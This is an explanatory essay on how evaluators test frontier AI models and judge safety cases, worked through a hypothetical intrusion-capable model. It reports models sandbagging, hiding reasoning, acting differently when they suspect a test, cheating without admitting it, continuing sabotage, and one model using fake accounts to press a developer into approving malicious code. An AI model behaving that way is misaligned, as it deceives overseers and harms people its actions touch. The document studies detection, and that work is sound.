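A model might also do worse than it can because a low score serves one of its goals, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can test for this by giving the model a motive to score low. They give it a short exam in a subject such as chemistry or cybersecurity and let it find a note in which its developers say they hope for a low score and plan to remove its knowledge if it does too well. If the model scores much worse with the note than without it, the evaluators have caught it sandbagging.

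This works only for motives that the evaluators think of. Other methods look for signs of hidden ability without supplying a motive. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published a comparison of ten of them, using an auditing game in which one team prepares models and another tries to identify which are sandbagging. The first team knows the right answer, which nobody does when testing ordinary models. But a model trained to underperform may do it differently from one that came to do it on its own.

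Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works. If M wrote that it had found a way in and would not use it, the engineer would know. This check is getting weaker because models can do more without writing anything down. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without showing its working. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

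That last difficulty offers some reassurance in M's case. A complete intrusion takes many steps, and M would have to fail convincingly 300 times, without a slip in its reasoning or actions, to hide the ability. Sandbagging on a multiple-choice exam would be far easier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues that the company's own models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations the possibility that they have more than the company believes.

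### Unrepresentative tasks

A model's results on one network are a poor guide to its results on another. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Mythos became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulation of an industrial control system in May, a month after it first completed the simulated company network. Anyone who had seen only the control system results in April would have greatly underestimated what Mythos could do to an ordinary company.

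The company tested M on one network, and a real one could be easier or harder to attack. The test network had no active defenders, which should have helped M. But a real company may have weaknesses that a simulation lacks, such as forgotten servers, reused passwords and contractors who click on malicious links. The company can learn little from 300 attempts on one network about how much M's success varies between networks. It would learn more from 30 attempts on each of ten networks.

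A set of tasks can also be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did too well for that, solving some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

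### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects it is being tested. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when this is happening, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which adds that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal a test.

The AI Security Institute, which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026, found the highest figure so far. In one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has the chance to do otherwise. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

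The 96% counts every run in which the model considered the possibility that it was in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or whether it then behaved differently. It also isn't directly comparable with earlier figures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives about 29% for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic got that figure from its own set of scenarios. More usefully, the paper reports that suspicion rose sharply in the scenarios that matter most for losing control of a model, such as those in which it might resist being shut down.

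Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that show what is going on inside the model, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

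According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the model often suspects it is being tested and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In its risk report three months earlier, it had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

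In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on what the model does. The complaint is fair, because a reader who learns that behaviour is "harder to predict" can't tell whether to lower her confidence by two points or forty.

Two experiments suggest that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice tested models in a honeypot, an environment that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice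 calls it very tentative.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages in which the model reasoned that it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, this is better evidence than a correlation that such reasoning affects behaviour. The effect was only partial, and the researchers suggest that removing the visible suspicion may leave some suspicion in place.

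Counting how often models say they suspect a test may therefore miss much of their suspicion. The LessWrong overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a shift towards awareness that models don't put into words. It suggests this happened because Anthropic accidentally trained two models in a way that rewarded them for how their reasoning looked. A future model that mentions tests in only 5% of runs might be less suspicious than Mythos 5.2, or it might just mention its suspicion less often.

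### Tests of behaviour and tests of ability

Evaluation awareness undermines tests of behaviour more directly than tests of ability. A test of behaviour measures what a model chooses to do, and that choice can change if the model believes it is being watched. The model can distort the result without an elaborate plan, just by doing what the testers seem to want, which its training has rewarded.

A test of ability measures whether a model can do something when it tries. Suspecting a test gives a model no reason to fail, and many models will try just as hard or harder. To spoil the result, the model also has to aim for a low score and be able to fail convincingly. M's 300 attempts are a test of ability, so even if M suspected a test in 96% of them, the engineer shouldn't discard the result. She should raise her estimate of the chance that M held back, by an amount that depends on whether M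 had any reason to. The same suspicion would much more seriously weaken a claim that M never attacks a network without permission.

Good behaviour in an evaluation can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when the investigators tested them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the evaluation. More runs of the same test can't settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in every run.

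### Why a success is easier to believe

If M had broken into the network even once, the engineer could have read the log, followed each step, and known that M can do it. Weak elicitation and sandbagging would not undermine that conclusion, because they make a model look less able than it is. A failure doesn't establish that M can't do it, because either of them could have caused the failure.

Evaluators' own wording often follows this pattern. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. METR wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model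 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this.

Tests of behaviour are also better at showing that a model will do something than that it won't. The AI Security Institute gave models the start of an act of sabotage and checked whether they continued it. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, which shows that it will sometimes continue sabotage. Claude Opus 4.7 never did, but this is weaker evidence that it wouldn't. The institute advises caution because of evaluation awareness and the limited range of misbehaviour it tested.

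The institute's investigators, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that bad behaviour in a test be treated as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A model that attacks people it thinks are simulated might never attack real ones, but the recommendation seems right, because a model that convinces itself on poor grounds that nobody is real could do the same outside the test.

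Successes need checking too, because the model may have cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models rarely admit to cheating and don't flag it in their reasoning. If M had got the password from a file that the testers left accessible, its success would show little about its skill at intrusion. An auditor can usually tell whether M cheated from the log of that one attempt. Confirming a failure is harder, because no log can show that M would have failed under every other prompt.

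The engineer would also learn much more from one success about whether M can break in than about how often it would. If M succeeded once in 300 attempts instead of never, it would plainly have the ability. The same calculation from a uniform prior would still give a confidence of 0.80 that the rate is under 1%, so the company's claim would probably still be true.

### What outside replication adds

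Suppose an outside team repeats the company's test with 300 more attempts, using the same prompts on the same network, and all of them fail. The engineer's confidence rises only from 0.856 to 0.898, because the new attempts share any flaws in the old ones. The repeat does help to rule out a miscount or dishonesty by the company, since her calculation assumed there was neither.

The team would help more by changing the test. It could write its own prompts, fine-tune M and build a second network. If M still failed, and this brought the engineer's doubt about the test down to 5%, her confidence after all 600 attempts would be 0.948. If M succeeded, the result would be even more useful, because it would show that the company's engineers had missed something.

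She should also find out what the outsiders did. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated AI research as low, and states that "external testing" by METR produced findings consistent with this. METR says in its summary that it based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on background trends. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. A second group of experts may well spot a bad inference that the first group missed, but if poor elicitation made the benchmark scores too low, both groups would be relying on those same scores.

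Even fully independent tests share a weak point because they all examine the same model. If M recognises tests and holds back, it may do so for every team that examines it from the outside. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that external evaluators therefore need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal workings. They can then look for signs that the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, or alter its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. An outside team could use this access to look for a cause of M's failures that 3,000 more attempts would never reveal.

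## What it takes to believe a safety case

An engineer who believes the claim about M has accepted a statement about one model on one network. A safety case for releasing M would combine that statement with many other premises, including claims about the customers, the monitoring and what staff would do in an emergency. To believe the top-level claim, a reviewer has to believe every premise and that together they are enough to support it.

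*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) argues that knowing a system is safe would take omniscience, so the best anyone can achieve is a well-justified belief. The justification should be "indefeasible", a term from the theory of knowledge. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a justification as indefeasible when the evidence and reasoning are so compelling, and people have considered and countered all credible doubts so thoroughly, that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision.

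An indefeasible justification doesn't require certainty. A reviewer may suspect that the company miscounted M's attempts by one or two and still have such a justification, because correcting the count wouldn't change the decision. She doesn't have one if she can easily imagine another week of work on the prompts overturning the decision. Developers and reviewers can also use this standard to judge when they can stop.

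Testing alone rarely justifies this much confidence. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the operating life of a type of airliner, which means about one per billion flying hours. Testing to that level would take about 115,000 years. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Similarly, if M has failed 300 attempts, the chance that it fails the next 300 is 301/601, or just over half, starting from a uniform prior.

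Aircraft engineers avoid this problem because the way they designed and checked the software already gives them good reason to think it has few or no serious faults. Nobody understands a model like M that well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that testing such a model from the outside gives very low confidence, and they recommend surrounding it with simpler, well-understood guards that check what it does.

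Assurance 2.0 is a method for reaching an indefeasible justification. A reviewer checks that the argument is valid, that the evidence supports each basic claim, that people have looked for defeaters and answered them, and that any remaining doubt is too small to matter. The method comes from work on conventional systems such as flight controls. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, using invented details. In the example, the developer claims that it can detect a kind of AI-enabled attack that nobody has thought of yet, and then take its model offline, within seven days.

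### Checking the logic

The seven-day claim rests on three narrower ones. Monitoring detects any new kind of attack within one day, the company revises its safety case within five more, and it takes the model offline within one day of finding that the top-level claim is no longer true. These claims don't guarantee the seven-day one, even though their limits add up to seven days, because none of them limits the time between revising the safety case and finding that the top-level claim is no longer true. If the revised case goes unread over a weekend, all three claims can be true and the model can still be running on day nine.

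Barrett and colleagues close the gap with a side-claim, an extra premise that explains why the other premises are enough. Here, the side-claim is that the three activities follow one another without delay. Adding it makes the step deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive. They say that if the premises only strongly suggest the conclusion, either the reasoning is fallacious or a premise is missing.

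Anyone can make a safety case's argument valid by adding the premise "if all this is true, the system is safe". Adding it puts the doubtful part in writing, where a reviewer can challenge it. In M's case, extending the conclusion from the test network to a customer's network requires a side-claim that the customer's network is no easier to break into. Few people would sign off on that claim without examining the customer's network.

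Software can check that every claim in a safety case connects to evidence or a stated assumption, but a person still has to read the text to find other faults. Barrett and colleagues give two examples of faults that a tidy diagram can hide. "Uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, might have a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than near the bottom. Or the evaluators might have designed a test on the assumption that models lack the ability being tested, which makes the argument circular.

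### Weighing the evidence

Evidence supports a basic claim in two stages. It first supports a claim about what somebody measured, such as "M failed 300 attempts on the test network". The reviewer then needs a reason to go from that measurement to a useful claim, such as "M cannot break into a customer's network".

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, but it had data only on planes that had returned. These had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with badly damaged engines were missing from the sample, and advised armouring the engines instead.

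A reviewer should also ask how well the evidence separates the claim from its rivals. One measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how probable it is if C is false:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

If M's test was sound and the engineer starts from a uniform prior, 300 failures are about 1,900 times as probable when M's success rate is below 1% as when it is above. That is very strong evidence for the lower rate. But the failures are about equally probable whether M lacks the skill or is holding back. The ratio between those two explanations is therefore about 1, and the failures are almost no evidence for either over the other.

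A similar calculation shows what further evidence is worth collecting. If E1 is the evidence she has and E2 is something new, then:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which E2 raises her confidence. It is large when E2 is unlikely given E1 alone but likely if the claim is true. After 300 failures by M, the uniform prior gives another failure a probability of 301/302, so seeing one can raise her confidence by at most a third of one per cent. She would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of M's internal workings.

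### Looking for defeaters

A defeater can challenge an argument's claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. In M's case, a log that shows M completing an intrusion would count directly against the claim. Missing records for half the attempts would weaken the evidence. If the test network turned out to be unusually hard to attack, the evidence would still be accurate but would no longer support the claim.

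In the seven-day example, the company's evidence that it can take its model offline in a day is a successful drill. Barrett and colleagues imagine a reviewer who has evidence that staff won't follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The drill still went well, but it is now a poor guide to a real emergency.

Once somebody attaches a defeater to a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby treat that claim and everything resting on it as unsupported until the defeater is answered. If the defeater is correct, the developer has to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is trivial. An unsupported claim may still be true. If M proved to be good at intrusions, a safety case that relied on its inability to carry them out would fail, but releasing M might still be safe if a guard stopped the attacks.

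The reviewer also needs to know how hard people looked for flaws in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues propose that a team with varied professional backgrounds first attack its own argument. One useful exercise is to imagine that the case has failed and ask for the most likely reason. Colleagues who didn't write the case then search it for weaknesses, as do outsiders, and the developer repairs it after each round. The defeaters stay on file with the answers to them. A reviewer should be suspicious of a short file, because it probably means that nobody looked.

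They leave open whether answering a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it. The answer probably depends on whether the reviewer had already allowed for the problem. If part of her 10% doubt about M's test was a worry that the time limit was too short, evidence that M never came close to the limit should raise her confidence. If the worry had never occurred to her, a good answer only restores her earlier confidence, and she may now wonder what else she has missed.

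### Doubts that remain

No developer can answer every doubt about a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some to stay in a finished case as residual doubts if someone shows that each poses little risk, given how likely it is to be a real problem and how bad the consequences would be. They also require counting these doubts, since ten minor doubts of the same kind may be acceptable when a hundred would not be. A doubt that is too serious to accept has to go back to the developer as a defeater.

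This step gave Barrett and colleagues the most trouble. Suppose the doubt is that monitoring might take longer than a day to detect a new kind of attack. To accept that doubt, somebody has to estimate how much harm the attack could do before it is detected. But the developer relies on monitoring because nobody knows what such attacks will look like, so nobody can estimate the harm confidently. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover whatever the attack turns out to be. This seems sensible for attacks on a company's computers, which it can often restore from backups, but it would help much less with irreversible harm, such as many deaths.

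### Combining the doubts

Small doubts add up quickly. Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of which have to be right, and a reviewer is 95% confident of each. If the steps are independent, she should be only about 60% confident that all ten are right (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

If she can't assume the steps are independent, she can guarantee only 0.50 confidence in the whole argument. In the worst case, the ten doubts of 5% apply in entirely different circumstances, so they add up to 50%. In the best case, they all have the same cause, and the whole argument is as good as any single step, at 0.95.

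| Steps, all of which must be right | 0.95 each, independent | 0.95 each, guaranteed | 0.99 each, independent | 0.99 each, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

A guarantee of 0 means that the confidence in the separate steps, taken alone, doesn't rule out that the whole argument fails, though the conclusion may still be true.

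Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to their seven-component example. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they would need to be about 99.3% confident in every component. They doubt that anybody could be that confident when the components include judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. They also gave the three narrower claims illustrative confidences of 48% for detection, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for taking the model offline. Multiplying these gives about 22% for the seven-day claim, and the guaranteed figure is 0.

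Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed both formulas, but in August 2025 they stopped recommending them for general use, partly because deleting part of an argument raises the calculated confidence by leaving less to doubt. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, the formula depends on how the claims support the conclusion. Given three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, confidence in the conclusion can range from 0.55 to 0.997. The low figure is the minimum when all three claims must be true. The high figure applies when the claims are independent checks on the same thing, so that the conclusion fails only if all three checks do.

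Multiplying the confidences is right for the seven-day claim, because each stage depends on the one before and its confidence already assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. So the 22% comes from weak inputs rather than an overly strict formula.

The result for independent checks is attractive to a developer, who could combine an argument that M can't break in with one that a monitor would stop it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, they are 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from analysing the code, that a program has no unreachable code. If the two methods are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. If they are only 90% sure that the methods are independent, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%.

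That last figure is too low, because testing alone gave 95% and a second successful check shouldn't reduce it. If the two methods overlap completely, the reviewer is still left with the 95% from testing. A better estimate is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

When parts of a safety case share a cause of doubt, they mostly fail together. Compared with independent doubts, this makes an argument stronger if every step has to be right, but weaker if it relies on a second safeguard in case the first fails. For example, if M behaves well whenever it suspects that someone is watching, this could undermine both the test of its abilities and the evidence that a monitor would catch it.

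### From confidence to a failure rate

A safety case has to establish how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. A result from reliability theory combines the two. Suppose a reviewer is (1 − x) confident that a system fails at most p of the time. In the worst case, the rate is exactly p if she is right, and the system fails every time if she is wrong. The chance of failure on a random occasion is then at most:

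(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = p + x − px

To claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, she might try to show that the true rate is at most 1 in 10,000. That uses 0.0001 of the 0.001 she is allowed and leaves about 0.0009 for her doubt, so she needs to be about 99.91% confident in the stricter figure. Even if she argued that the system never fails, she would need to be 99.9% confident in that argument. At 95% confidence, no safety case can guarantee a rate better than 1 in 20 this way.

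For M, a safety failure is a successful intrusion. An engineer who is 90% confident that M succeeds in fewer than 1 attempt in 100 can guarantee only that the chance of success on a random attempt is at most 10.9% (0.01 + 0.10 − 0.001). Nearly all of that 10.9% comes from her 10% doubt about the claim.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and a reviewer can often lower it by estimating how bad things would be if she were wrong, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "chain of confidence" reasoning. If the engineer has good grounds to think that M would succeed in at most 10% of attempts even if the company's claim is false, the bound falls to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.9%. But those grounds can't depend on the 300 failures, because if the claim is false, M may have been holding back in those attempts.

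### Whether to trust the numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They made small changes to the inventors' examples and found that every method could give implausible results. In one example, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, confidence was 95% in one part of an argument and 50% in the other, for an average of 72.5%. Splitting the stronger part into ten smaller parts, each also at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

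Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods use calculation where logic is needed. They would reject an argument before calculating anything if its list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. If somebody calculated anyway, their method would give 0.009%. They call the splitting example contrived, because confidence in a tenth of a test campaign should be lower than confidence in the whole campaign.

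The first reply is convincing. The second is less convincing for AI, where there is no natural number of hazards and the developer decides how to divide them. Neither reply addresses Graydon and Holloway's finding that supporters of these methods usually illustrate them with examples rather than checking them against experiments or history. Nobody has shown that safety cases rated at 95% are right 95% of the time.

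Practitioners are also wary of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated body of evidence to one number. To make the numbers less subjective, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts. Other people can repeat this exercise, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

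Words can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby now use numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak points, and say that the absolute values mean little. On that view, the 22% for the seven-day claim is useful for identifying detection as the weakest of the three stages, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that the company will meet its deadline.

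### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. A model schemes when it knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. They argue that to do severe harm this way, a model needs both stealth, which includes reasoning about how people oversee it, and situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and the setting it operates in. They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no concerning level of either in the leading models of the time. They conclude that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

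The argument is strong if both abilities are necessary. This is easy to believe about stealth, since scheming is covert by definition. The evidence is also less vulnerable than M's to a model failing on purpose. To do that convincingly, a model would have to realise it was being tested and hide what it could do, which takes some of the same abilities the tests look for. This protection is incomplete, because deliberately failing a hard test may take less skill than passing it.

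The argument is weakest when extended from those models to later ones. In the AI Security Institute's pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, reported in December 2026, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is a strong reason not to assume that a current model lacks situational awareness, although it isn't the same as passing DeepMind's tests. A reviewer could have found the argument persuasive in 2025 and still need new results before believing its conclusion about any model released since.

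### Objections to relying on safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, so she wants engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe. Supporters of safety cases largely agree, and Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. An AI developer could introduce this bias simply by choosing a test task harder than the dangerous one, so that its model fails the test and appears safe.

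Barrett and colleagues answer that developers can make the best case for their system if somebody else has the job of attacking it. They compare this to a court, where a defence lawyer can argue one side as strongly as possible without harm because a prosecutor argues the other. They also mention an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, in particular that they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

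The reply depends on the reviewer's access, time and independence. A prosecutor can demand documents and call witnesses, and neither side pays the judge. An outside reviewer who has two weeks and sees only what the developer chooses to share can't correct the developer's bias as fully.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Safety cases could discourage honest inquiry if a company can release M only with a finished argument that M is safe, because its staff would then have a reason to write one whether or not they believed it. If they were asked instead to estimate the risk and give the evidence on both sides, they would be free to report that the risk is high.

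Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a rubber-stamping exercise, which was a central criticism of the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. Their reply shows that safety cases needn't damage inquiry, but the pressure to reach a particular conclusion remains. A company could reduce that pressure by asking a second team to write the best case against release and giving both cases to the reviewer. Bloomfield and Rushby support such counter-cases, partly because they make it easier to see where people disagree about values rather than facts.

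Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers rely on finding no problem in a finished model. Engineers test aircraft engines by firing birds into them, but those tests are one step in a long argument about the design. Feakins and colleagues say that no other safety-critical industry would consider testing at the end enough. They would have a safety case also cover decisions about what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow.

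Clymer and colleagues' framework concentrates on deployment, but they say that others could adapt it to decisions about training. Records from development would help even a reviewer who is deciding about a finished model and can't change how the company trained it, because the records are a different kind of evidence from test results. If M's developers had removed material about network intrusions from its training data, and had checked on smaller models that this worked, the reviewer would have a reason, independent of M's behavior in the test, to expect M to fail. If the developers kept no such records, more testing later would not replace them.

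## Using a report as a working assumption in research

A researcher who doubts a report can still build on it. The one who labels M's sessions "failed" thinks the claim about M is as likely to be false as true, but he uses it because he needs some premise to proceed. If the claim is false, he loses some work, which is a much smaller loss than a customer would suffer from a break-in. He can therefore reasonably start with less confidence than belief requires.

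### Worth pursuing before it is worth believing

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists can have good reason to work on a theory they don't accept. In his view, scientists should decide which theory to accept, meaning to treat as if it were true, by comparing how many important problems each has solved so far. They should decide which to work on by comparing how fast each is making progress. A young theory has usually solved fewer problems than its older rivals, but it may be progressing faster. One of Laudan's examples is John Dalton's atomic theory in the early nineteenth century.

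If scientists worked only on theories they already accepted, nobody would develop a new one far enough to make it acceptable. Laudan also thought that a scientist could sensibly work on two contradictory theories, which she couldn't do if working on a theory required believing it. John Dewey had a similar idea. *Cognitive attitudes and values in science* summarises Matthew Brown's reading of Dewey, in which affirming a proposition only means regarding it as worth investigating further.

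An engineer might think there is a 10% chance that M holds back during tests and still spend a month investigating it, because few people have looked inside M for signs of this. In Lacey's terms, she adopts the idea to direct her research.

Laudan's argument fits her project better than the labelling researcher's, because she is investigating the idea and her work will tend to show whether it is true. The labelling researcher is using the claim about M to study something else, and he could finish without learning anything about how often M succeeds. He has to justify using the claim by how little he would lose if it were false.

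### Useful assumptions and deliberate simplifications

Scientists also use premises that they know are false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such a premise a felicitous falsehood, and says it is "true enough" if its inaccuracy doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. One of her favourite examples is the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other, and at ordinary pressures the error is small. The law isn't true enough for an engineer who wants to liquefy a gas, because gases turn liquid through the attraction that it leaves out.

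*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Elgin's work to decisions about advanced AI. It defines a useful assumption as a proposition that people accept in order to reason, analyse or decide, whether or not it is true. A felicitous falsehood is a deliberate inaccuracy that helps people understand something by exposing a structure or mechanism that the full details would hide.

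The claim about M is a useful assumption. M's security team might also use a deliberate simplification and treat every intrusion attempt as having an independent 1 in 100 chance of success. Real intrusions take many steps, and M may get stuck at the same one every time, but the simplification is accurate enough for deciding how many incidents the staff should prepare to handle. It doesn't help the team decide which part of the network to strengthen, because it leaves out the steps.

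The team should check these premises in different ways. Evidence that M succeeds more often than 1 time in 100 would count against the assumption. To check the coin, the team has to ask whether including the missing steps would change the answer it is looking for. The fact that intrusions have many steps wouldn't by itself count against the coin, because the team knew that when it chose the coin. As *Cognitive attitudes and values in science* notes in discussing Angela Potochnik's work, people can sensibly accept a false model as a source of understanding, but it would make no sense to believe it is true.

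Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the danger that the agent might scheme. They found that searching for simplifications, and asking whether each was true enough, was among the most valuable additions to ordinary safety-case practice. They also designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands a case, but haven't yet given the tests to anyone.

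### When to start and when to test first

Another researcher wants to study how security staff respond to failed intrusions, with M as the attacker. The study takes 10 units of work, and she wastes all 10 if M succeeds too often. A test that would settle the question would take 3 units. She shares the engineer's confidence of 0.856 in the claim about M.

If she starts at once, she wastes (1 − 0.856) × 10 = 1.44 units on average. If she tests first, she always uses 3 units on the test but never starts a doomed study. Starting at once therefore saves 1.56 units on average. The two options are equal when (1 − c) × 10 = 3, where c is her confidence in the claim, so she should skip the test at any confidence above 0.70. An engineer who was only 70% confident could not assure a release meeting that the claim is true.

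| Confidence in the claim | Expected waste if she starts at once | Cheaper option | Chance that five such independent claims all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.951 | 0.49 | Start | 78% |
| 0.856 | 1.44 | Start | 46% |
| 0.70 | 3.00 | Equal | 17% |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | Test | 3% |

The comparison assumes that the study is worth doing. At a confidence of 0.856, this means its results must be worth at least 10 / 0.856 = 11.7 units if the claim is true. Otherwise, her time would be better spent on something else. The labelling researcher can start at a confidence of 0.5 without a test because a false claim would spoil only some of his labels.

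The risk grows quickly with the number of claims, as the last column of the table shows. If the study rests on five independent claims and she is 85.6% confident of each, the chance that all five hold is 0.856^5, or 46%. She will probably waste the work, and her expected waste rises to 5.4 units. Testing all five claims at 3 units each would take more work than the study. Without the tests, the results would have to be worth about 22 units to justify starting.

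She may be able to redesign the study instead. If each claim supported a separate fifth of the work, a false one would waste 2 units rather than 10, and her expected waste would fall back to 1.44 units. She could also start with the part of the study that would reveal a false claim soonest. With a single claim, if she always discovered that it was false after 4 units of work, her expected waste would be 0.58 units.

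This calculation covers only the researcher's own work, so the figure of 1.44 units helps very little in deciding whether to go ahead if somebody else could get hurt.

### Models that help build other models

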